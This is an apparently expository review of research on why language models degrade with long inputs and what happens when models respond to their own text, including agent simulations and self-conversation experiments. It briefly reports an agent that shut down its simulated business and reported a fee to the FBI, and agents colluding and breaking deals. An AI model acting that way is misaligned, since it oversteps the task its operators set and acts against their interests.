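Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, work out how far the evidence must stand out. To guarantee it a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in a text of $T$ tokens, its score must exceed every other score by

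$$\ln\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

A 90% share requires a margin of 9.1 with 1,000 tokens, 12.6 with 32,000 and 16.0 with a million. The weights that produce the scores do not change after training, so nothing ensures that the margin widens as the text gets longer.

Bansal and colleagues call the resulting failure score dilution and consider it a main cause of poor performance on long inputs. The term also covers competition from other tokens. If $m$ of them score within $\Delta$ of the evidence, the evidence's share of attention can't exceed $1/(1+me^{-\Delta})$, so 100 tokens within 2 points keep that share below 7%.

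In tests, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had to find a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, or one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the code or the log grew. Letting the models think before answering helped with short inputs but hardly at all with the longest. The theory predicts this, because a thinking token can pass on only as much of the evidence as it picks up through its own attention. But the added code and transactions resemble the evidence, so these tests don't show how much of the drop came from the number of added tokens and how much from their similarity to the evidence.

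The proposed remedy gives the explanation some support. After the model has processed the text, the remedy trains it for a few steps on random passages from that text, updating only the matrices that compute queries. Keys and values stay fixed, so any benefit must come from a change in where the model attends. On two collections of long-text tasks, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 and 14.1 points. The training may have worked by widening the margin, or it may have adapted the model's attention to the text in some other way.

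### Neutral text and contradictory statements

To separate the effects of length and content, an experiment has to keep the length fixed and change only the filler. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) does this with five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each trial contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code.

Liu built four versions of every trial. The first has no filler, and the second has neutral filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The third has competing statements of the same form as the evidence, each with a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. The fourth has neutral filler that the model can't attend to, but the evidence stays as far from the question as in the second version. The first few tokens remain visible, because removing the attention sink can disrupt a model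 by itself. Liu calls this a visible-control design because it lets us compare hiding the filler with leaving the same filler visible.

The loss measures how much less probable the correct code becomes:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{no filler}}}{p_{\text{with filler}}}$$

These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler | Median loss at 32,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 0.96 to 0.99 at 32,000 tokens |
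| Neutral, hidden | 1.20 | 0.48 to 0.54 at 32,000 tokens |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.11 to 0.21 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens |

A loss of 4.76 means that the correct code became about 117 times less probable. The neutral filler had almost no effect on its probability. Liu reports that three of the other models also kept an accuracy of at least 0.97 with neutral filler in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

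Nearly all the decline in performance came from competing statements that contradicted the evidence by giving a different code for the river, which happened because the nouns were random. Statements about the codes of other nouns hardly affected performance. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models had an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 without a conflict and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Loss rose with the number of conflicts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 with no conflict, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more.

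This makes the drop to 0.11 less surprising. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a careful human reader would have to guess. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflict, and those of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 on average. A model that split its probability evenly between two codes would have a loss of 0.69. The measured loss of 1.37 is higher, perhaps because the model often became confident in the wrong code. The experiment shows convincingly that neutral text can be harmless, but it gives less evidence about competing codes that a careful reader could rule out.

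### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

For each trial, Liu also measured the attention mass on the evidence, which is the share of attention from the question's last token to the evidence, averaged over eight heads. For each configuration, Liu selected the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when there was no filler.

Across 126,473 trials with 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the attention mass explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention mass explained 32% of the variance in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 2% and 3% for length.

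The relationship between attention mass and loss is nonlinear. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The model could therefore lose about half of its usual attention to the evidence with little effect.

Attention predicts the answers in these results but might not cause them, since Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed with it. A conflict could lower both the attention on the evidence and the probability of the correct code. Conflicts do seem to account for much of the relationship. In contexts without them, where the losses were small, attention mass explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. But after accounting for attention mass, the number of conflicts added at most 4 percentage points to the explained variance, as expected if conflicts lower the probability of the correct code by drawing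 attention away from the evidence. Forcing the selected heads to attend to the evidence in failed trials would test this more directly. The results also come from a single synthetic task, in which the question repeats the wording of the evidence almost exactly.

### The dispute over hidden filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler into short problems, between the information needed and the question, and had the models recite the information word for word to check that they could still find it. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on such problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

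They then hid the filler from attention while leaving the information and the question just as far apart. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
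| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Hidden tokens receive no attention, so neither dilution nor competition can explain these drops. Du and colleagues concluded that input length alone hurts performance.

Liu reproduced the effect on exam questions, where 30,000 hidden tokens lowered the scores of two other models by 11 to 18 points. But in the river task, hiding the filler roughly halved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the same filler left visible did no harm. The evidence is equally far from the question in both cases, so distance alone can't be the cause. Liu attributes the drop to the gap that the hidden tokens leave. In training, a model that attends to a token 30,000 positions back can normally also attend to the tokens in between, so it never encounters such a gap. Liu argues that the effect of the gap is separate from the effect of length.

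A detail in the earlier results supports this reply. When Du and colleagues used 30,000 visible spaces as filler, Llama lost 19.4 points on writing code, but it lost 50 points when they hid the filler. If hiding the filler only removed a distraction, Llama should have lost fewer points than it did with the spaces.

The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Du and colleagues also connect their results to position biases that models acquire in training. The remaining dispute is whether visible but irrelevant text harms reasoning, as opposed to looking up a fact. Du and colleagues found that it does, even when all the information is directly before the question. In that setup, adding 30,000 spaces at the start of the input lowered accuracy by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral.

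Spaces may be a poor choice of neutral filler, however. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on exam questions with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers. Accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the same text hidden and only 36.0% with spaces. The spaces might have created false attention sinks, as long runs of nearly identical tokens can in some models. They did no such damage at 2,048 tokens, which fits this explanation if the effect requires many copies, but nobody seems to have checked for false sinks in these tests. Liu also didn't try visible neutral text on exam questions beyond 4,000 tokens, so length alone might still harm reasoning.

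Larger commercial models usually lost less. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics. But a Claude model lost 68 points on exam questions, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Du and colleagues also propose having the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The improvement doesn't help settle the dispute, because a short copy would remove dilution, competition and unfamiliar distances all at once.

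### Context rot in larger models

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) of Chroma, which develops retrieval software, tested a wider range of models, 18 in all, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They found in every experiment that performance declined as inputs grew, and their title has become a common name for this decline.

In one experiment, researchers hid a sentence in a long text of essays or research papers and asked models a question about it. The less the question resembled the sentence, the faster performance fell as the text grew longer. The formula for attention share could explain this. An indirect question probably gives the evidence a lower score, so the evidence still gets most of the attention in a short text but not in a long one, like the evidence with a score of 8 in the table above. Liu's near-identical wording would then be the easiest case, and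 neutral text may reduce performance more when the match is indirect.

Hong and colleagues also added sentences that a careful reader could rule out. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one of the added sentences gave advice from a college professor. One such sentence lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the text got longer. This is better evidence for competition than Liu's contradictory codes, because the question still had one correct answer, but the experiment didn't measure attention.

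Another result fits none of the three explanations well. All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, although this left the number of tokens and the subject matter unchanged. They suggest that the structure of a text may affect attention, but don't claim to explain how.

The simplest task in "Context Rot" was to copy a list of repeated words with one odd word in it, such as "apples" among many copies of "apple". The lists ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and every model got worse as the list grew. Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. They often kept repeating the common word until they reached the output limit.

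Copying by matching is almost useless here, because an induction head at "apple" finds thousands of earlier matches and nearly all of them are followed by another "apple". To place the odd word correctly, the model has to track how many words it has written, which is hard to represent over long runs of identical tokens. The output in this task also grows with the input, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

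Some models drifted into text that was not in the list. Given 5,000 words, mostly "golden", Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach, then kept repeating this. Given a list of "oranges", Gemini 2.5 Pro produced what looks like the web address of a news story about Orange County. These outputs resemble the failure that Yona and colleagues traced to false attention sinks. Part of the decline in this task may therefore come from repetition, and that part would be weak evidence of how models handle contracts or other long documents.

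### Where the evidence is in the text

Models sometimes recall information from the beginning or end of a text better than from the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Hong and colleagues placed their sentence at 11 positions and found no notable difference in recall, so the pattern depends on the task.

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, EACL, March 2026) tested language models on random tokens, where meaning can't help. Each prompt contained five three-token sequences, separated by about 200 random tokens. All five sequences had the same second token, but their first and third tokens were unique. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one sequence, and the model had to predict the third.

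Bajaj and colleagues conclude that recall was weakest for sequences in the middle of the prompt. The individual results are less uniform, since recall in Llama, Mistral and Qwen generally improved towards the end.

They also switched off the strongest induction heads in four transformers and measured how well the models recalled which token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced recall more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The largest difference in probability was only about 0.0002, but it occurred in a Llama model that often gave these tokens a probability of around 0.001. So the heads that help sustain repetition loops also help a model find information in its input. If such a head handled Liu's question, it would match every statement about the river equally well, and its attention would be split among the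 conflicting codes.

Mamba and other models built wholly or partly without attention showed similar position biases. A theory about softmax attention therefore can't fully explain why position matters.

### Whether agents break down because the context is full

Agents are models that use tools repeatedly to complete a task. Each action and its result are added to the input, which can become very long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model used an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns per problem. The paper argues that the accumulated text harms agents because old and mistaken passages keep influencing what the model writes.

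*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) examined whether a full context causes agents to break down. Its agents ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, ordering goods by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. All the models had runs that went wrong, usually after a small misunderstanding. An agent would assume a delivery had arrived, get an error when it tried to stock the machine, and then pursue an imaginary problem instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them.

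The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, along with any notes they looked up. If a growing context caused the breakdowns, we would expect sales to stop while this memory was filling. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17.

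That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove much, because an agent that uses many messages per simulated day would probably fill its memory and stop selling sooner. Backlund and Petersson also found that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Their results rule out a full memory as the only cause of the breakdowns, but longer inputs could still be one of several causes.

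In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up one number per turn in a list and adding it. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B had made an error in more than half of its runs. To separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content, they then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

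When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even though the length stayed about the same. This is causal evidence that a model's earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely, including in larger models. Smaller models lost accuracy even when the history had no errors, so length itself also affected them. When Qwen3 models generated reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on the earlier errors.

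Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors in their task. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on tasks such as tracking account balances and found that success fell faster with a shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by about 0.50 with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed information that the agent might have needed, so the comparison doesn't show that length is harmless.

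Losing history can make agents less efficient. During training in *T1* (2026), a wrong setting caused 98.3% of attempts to summarise the agents' full history to fail, leaving them with only a short fragment. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

An agent may repeat work because it has too little history or too much. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which web agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came within a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in the context.

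Newer agents seem to break down less dramatically. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models from 2026 manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. All 15 runs ended with more money than they began with, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple set of stocking rules, finishing with an average of 309,000 yuan against 211,000 for the rules. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

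Daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs. On day 163 of one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to stock four machines with more units of a product than the warehouse had. It corrected the mistake, then made the same four requests on day 168. In a Kimi K3 run, the agent ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, even though some of them weren't selling. These agents kept working but didn't learn much from the results.

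Other recent results also leave plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version with three competing agents. The competition makes the two figures hard to compare. On the 30 Android programming tasks described in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completely solved 40%, though its runs got about 81% of the way to a solution on average.

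These frontier results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from long contexts, because the tests didn't vary the context separately from the task. One could do this in AutoVend by pausing a run on day 136 and continuing it with two copies of the agent. One copy would keep the full conversation, while the other would start a new conversation with the same warehouse, sales records and notes. If the second copy earned more, the old conversation would account for part of the shortfall.

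## What happens when a model responds to its own text

The long histories that made agents less reliable consisted partly of text the agents had written. In other experiments, the model responds almost entirely to its own text.

People use "self-reference" to mean at least four things. A model can write about itself, as when a user asks whether it is conscious. It can also revise its own answer repeatedly, talk with a copy of itself, or split up a task and give the parts to copies of itself. None of these changes the model's weights, unlike training on model-written data, and the damage that such training can cause is a separate subject.

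A model can write about itself in a single answer, without rereading its own output, and it can rewrite a sentence about the US Senate for fifty rounds without mentioning itself.

### Small preferences applied many times

Suppose a model rewrites a text $T_n$ with the same prompt in every round. If $P$ is the mapping from the old version to the new one, then

$$T_{n+1} = P(T_n)$$

The model gets no new facts between rounds, so any preference built into $P$ acts again each time. As a toy example, give each message in a conversation between two copies a warmth score from 0 to 1. Each reply keeps 90% of the previous message's warmth and adds 0.05:

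$$w_{n+1} = 0.9\,w_n + 0.05$$

A reply to a neutral message has a warmth of 0.05. After ten replies the score is 0.33, and after thirty it is 0.48. It approaches 0.5, the fixed point at which a reply is as warm as the message before it. A conversation that starts at 1 also approaches 0.5. If each reply kept 95% of the previous message's warmth instead of 90%, the limit would be 1, the top of the scale.

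If a person always wrote neutral messages, the model's replies would stay at 0.05 and nobody would notice the preference. So a model whose replies to users seem moderate can still end up producing extreme text in a conversation with a copy of itself.

### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, showing each model only the latest version. The models soon alternated between two wordings, although many others were possible. GPT-4o-mini, for example, called the filibuster a safeguard against a majority of senators, then a protection, then a safeguard again.

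The score for a two-step cycle is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version of the text and the one two rounds earlier. Edit distance is the amount of change needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical, so a perfect cycle scores 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar weakened the cycle in GPT-4o-mini but didn't remove it. With that prompt, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

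Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to the reversibility of paraphrasing, since the original is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. A paraphrase also has to differ from its source, so there can be no fixed point and the shortest possible cycle is two steps. When the model was also given the previous version and had to avoid repeating either text, it settled into a three-step cycle. Polishing, clarifying, making a text more formal and translating it back and forth also produced two-step cycles, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87.

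The model is given only the latest version, so it must arrive again at the wording from two rounds ago without induction heads copying it from that earlier version. Different models also seem to share some of these wording preferences, since the cycle continued when four models took turns.

However, the experiment made cycles more likely by keeping the most probable of the model's ten candidates in each round. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 0.73.

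### Chains that keep producing new sentences

With ordinary random sampling, a model can keep producing new wordings for a long time. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took the first sentences of 450 documents and had four models rephrase each one 50 times, showing the model only the latest version each time.

Under greedy decoding, the chains usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 to 31 different sentences per chain, depending on the type of text.

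In longer runs of 500 steps, at least 66% of the chains in each of the three collections still produced a sentence between steps 451 and 500 that had not appeared before. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer sentences. The chains were therefore not just approaching a cycle slowly.

Repeated rewriting can raise or lower diversity. A chain of rewrites that starts from one sentence has no diversity at first, so any randomness adds some. But if the model rewrites a hundred different sentences into the same stock phrase, diversity falls. Geng and colleagues make this point using entropy, which can rise or fall depending on the starting texts and the model.

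These results conflict less with the two-step cycles than they seem to. Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if even one character differed, whereas Wang and colleagues measured rough similarity. Geng and colleagues also estimated that a typical long chain spent between 62% and 74% of its time on about ten sentences. So with sampling, the attractor looks more like a neighbourhood that the chain keeps returning to than a loop it can't leave.

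### Self-critique without new evidence

Repetition does little harm when a model is only rephrasing a text, but self-critique is supposed to correct mistakes. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested self-critique with three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each of 144 runs, a model revised its answer ten times. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions. In half of the runs, the model received one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third step.

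Without the check, the average edit distance between successive versions fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two steps to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. It fell 84% for Claude 3 Haiku but only 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly. After the check, the amount of change rose by 28%.

DeVilling concludes that reflection without outside evidence approaches "epistemic stasis". The accuracy result supports this for these three models, all now old. The falling edit distance is weaker evidence, because DeVilling prompted the models to improve their answers without adding new information, and a model that has reached a correct answer should stop changing it. Only 9 of 24 unchecked GPT-4o-mini runs met DeVilling's main criterion for a plateau.

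The rebound also doesn't show that the check improved the answers, because a wrong edit counts as change too. An irrelevant interruption at the third step would have been a useful control.

### Copies working on parts of a task

A model that calls itself on sub-tasks may not be in a feedback loop. In the "recursive language model" designed by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, the model works in a programming environment that holds a long document. It writes code to search the document and can call a copy of itself on an excerpt. Each copy reads different material, so every call brings in new information.

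Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, compared depth one, where the copies can only answer, with depth two, where they can also use the environment and call further copies. The comparison used 20 questions per condition. One task was to find a number hidden in a long text, and the other was to classify and count many entries.

| Model and task | Direct answer | Depth one | Depth two |
|---|---|---|---|
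| DeepSeek v3.2, finding | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, finding | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, counting | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, counting | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Extra depth never helped. DeepSeek's average time on the finding task rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 seconds at depth one and 345 seconds at depth two. On one counting question, it spent over 12 minutes writing out its classifications and checking answers it already had.

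The accuracy figures are less reliable. A drop from 85% to 70% is three questions out of 20, and Wang ran each condition only once. DeepSeek found the right answers but scored 0% because it explained them at length. Some errors under recursion were also formatting errors, such as returning a line of code instead of the result.

In another failure at depth two, DeepSeek ignored the document and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics. But the question printed in Wang's paper asks for the magic numbers "for unknown", apparently because a name was missing. The study gives a practical reason to limit depth, but little evidence that calling a copy of itself disturbs a model in some special way.

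### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The best-known result on self-conversation comes from the Claude Opus 4 system card, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emojis or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 conversations, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training.

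The figure of 90% or more applies to talk of consciousness. For the spiritual ending, the card gives only "most", although later papers sometimes apply the 90% figure to the whole progression.

The ending also depended on the copies having to keep replying, even after they had said goodbye. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after thanking each other but before the spiritual stage.

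The state also appeared in automated safety tests that Anthropic ran, in which another model gave Claude specific tasks, including harmful ones. Claude entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of these tests. One test began with plans for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended with Buddhist phrases.

Later Claude models tend to end up elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common topic for several models, each with 200 conversations of 30 turns:

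| Model | Most common topic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | about 50% |

The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than in its own system card, probably because this count assigns each conversation one main topic instead of recording every topic mentioned. The topics still clearly change between models. Most of them concern the model or the conversation, but the conversations no longer usually end up discussing cosmic unity.

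### End states in other models

Models from other developers can reach something like the spiritual state too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached this state within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

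Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than the characteristics of any particular model. That is hard to reconcile with the three models that didn't reach it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the classification, and it had to place each stretch of conversation in one of six stages leading up to the spiritual ones. A judge given such a list may be biased toward finding the expected progression.

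*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examined 20-turn debates on 20 controversial policy questions, in which each model faced either a copy of itself or a different model. The study turned each message into a vector representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When models debated their own copies, different models' conversations started close together and drifted apart, and each model tended to finish in its own region. The same pattern appeared when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

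Their main score is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own final messages, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. If the two models have spreads $W_A$ and $W_B$, and their centres are a distance $D$ apart, the score works out as

$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A}$$

This score is above 1 whenever there is any variation. Two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence.

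When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Some of this movement may be chance, since an unusual result in the baseline debate would make the next one look like a step towards the partner. But habits also spread. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

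In February 2026, another set of experiments ran many models for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures, and Grok drifted into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others, although its copies exchanged empty messages after a series of goodbyes. A list of rules against designing systems didn't stop GPT-5.2, which by turn 22 had again built a branching decision procedure, this time for choosing a ten-minute task.

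### Trained character or older habits

One explanation for these end states is that conversation amplifies the character a model acquired in training. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed this for Claude: each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, much as in the warmth example. This would explain why end states differ between models and between generations of Claude. GPT-5.2's endless frameworks also look like exaggerated helpfulness.

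The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 fit together especially well, even though they come from three sources that used different prompts. Haiku talked about the conversation itself in Anthropic's count and in Ko and Geiping's debates, and it mostly stayed out of the spiritual state in the conversations that Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran.

However, Ko and Geiping found that models don't amplify every tendency. When the models weren't assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support for a proposal instead of becoming steadily more extreme. In the toy example, this would correspond to a tendency with a fixed point near its starting value. Researchers who explain degenerate outputs by amplification therefore need to specify which tendencies grow, and at present they mostly identify them afterwards.

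The other explanation is that a conversation between two assistants is so unlike the fine-tuning examples that the model reverts to patterns from pre-training, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. This could explain why models from four developers produce similar mystical language, since they were presumably trained on much of the same text.

The February experiments tested this on OLMo, whose developers publish versions from intermediate stages of training. The endings changed a lot from stage to stage:

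| Stage of training after pre-training | Typical conversation between copies |
|---|---|
| Early training on example responses | Repeated safety advice with ever longer chains of postscripts |
| Late training on example responses | Identical paragraphs passed back and forth |
| Training on preferences between responses | Varied, including code tutorials and a fantasy story |
| Early reinforcement learning | Varied, with detailed discussions of physics and biology |
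| Later reinforcement learning | Short meditative phrases in four of five conversations |

These results count against a simple return to patterns learned in pre-training. All these versions share the same pre-training, so we would expect more similar endings if that were the explanation. The meditative style appeared late, after a training stage that had produced varied conversations. But there were only five conversations per version, and the finished OLMo models had no single consistent ending. The results also don't rule out that later training makes some pre-training patterns more likely to appear.

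### A direction away from the assistant

The nearest thing to a mechanism comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or prophet. They then averaged the hidden states for each role and subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the normal assistant:

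$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

This direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely the model's current state resembles its usual persona. It nearly matched the main direction along which the roles differed, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant end and bards and ghosts at the other.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' hidden states away from the assistant persona, the models took on other identities more readily. With a strong push, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often invented a human biography. This is causal evidence that leaving the assistant persona can produce the mystical style without a conversation between copies of a model.

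Part of the axis apparently forms during pre-training. When the researchers pushed pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end of it, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and much less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose. So both explanations may be partly right: models may learn the mystical voice in pre-training, while later training determines how easily they adopt it.

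Lu and colleagues also tracked models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end while coding or editing text, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply.

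So drift seems to have little tendency to continue on its own, at least in these conversations, and a practical request would bring the model back. Two copies talking to each other rarely make practical requests, and if one drifts, its message becomes the prompt that makes the other drift. Applying this to self-conversation is an inference, because Lu and colleagues always used a different model as the user.

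Their method for preventing drift could test it. At several layers, they set a minimum value $\tau$ for the hidden state's position along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length one, the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3, the formula adds 2. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. This method cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores overall. Applying it to both copies of the model in a long conversation would show whether the mystical endings depend on the axis. GPT-5.2's frameworks might well still appear, since they look like an excess of assistant behavior, which a minimum doesn't limit.

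Nobody has identified a circuit for any of these end states. The axis shows that a broad change in persona corresponds to a direction inside the model, but it doesn't show which attention heads or neurons move the model along that direction during a conversation. The evidence is much less detailed than it is for induction heads or false attention sinks.

### Whether it matters that the text is about the model

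Conversations between copies of a model often turn to consciousness, and self-reference may be the cause. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) comes close to this view. It reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models described subjective experience when prompted to keep their attention on their own processing. These descriptions were more alike across the three families than those in any control condition, which the paper interprets as a sign of an attractor.

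The similarity shows that such prompts reliably produce a certain kind of text, but not that a model returns to that kind of text after a disturbance, as it should if the text were an attractor. Models trained on similar writing about minds and machines might also give similar answers to an unusual question on that subject.

Feeding a model its own output is enough to make it settle into a pattern. The paraphrasing models alternated between versions of ordinary sentences, and Ko and Geiping's models reached their own end points while debating public policy. In the February experiments, two copies of GPT-5.2 started by discussing climbing and ended up repeating a slogan about gym grades to each other. Two copies of Grok, one playing a user who wanted help with a spreadsheet, ended up boasting about video games and fantasy football in capital letters.

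Text about the model itself probably affects where a conversation goes. Lu and colleagues found that pressing a model to reflect on its own processes pushed it away from the assistant persona. But emotional confessions and requests for a particular literary voice had the same effect, so prompts about the model may be just one of several kinds that call for something other than a practical answer.

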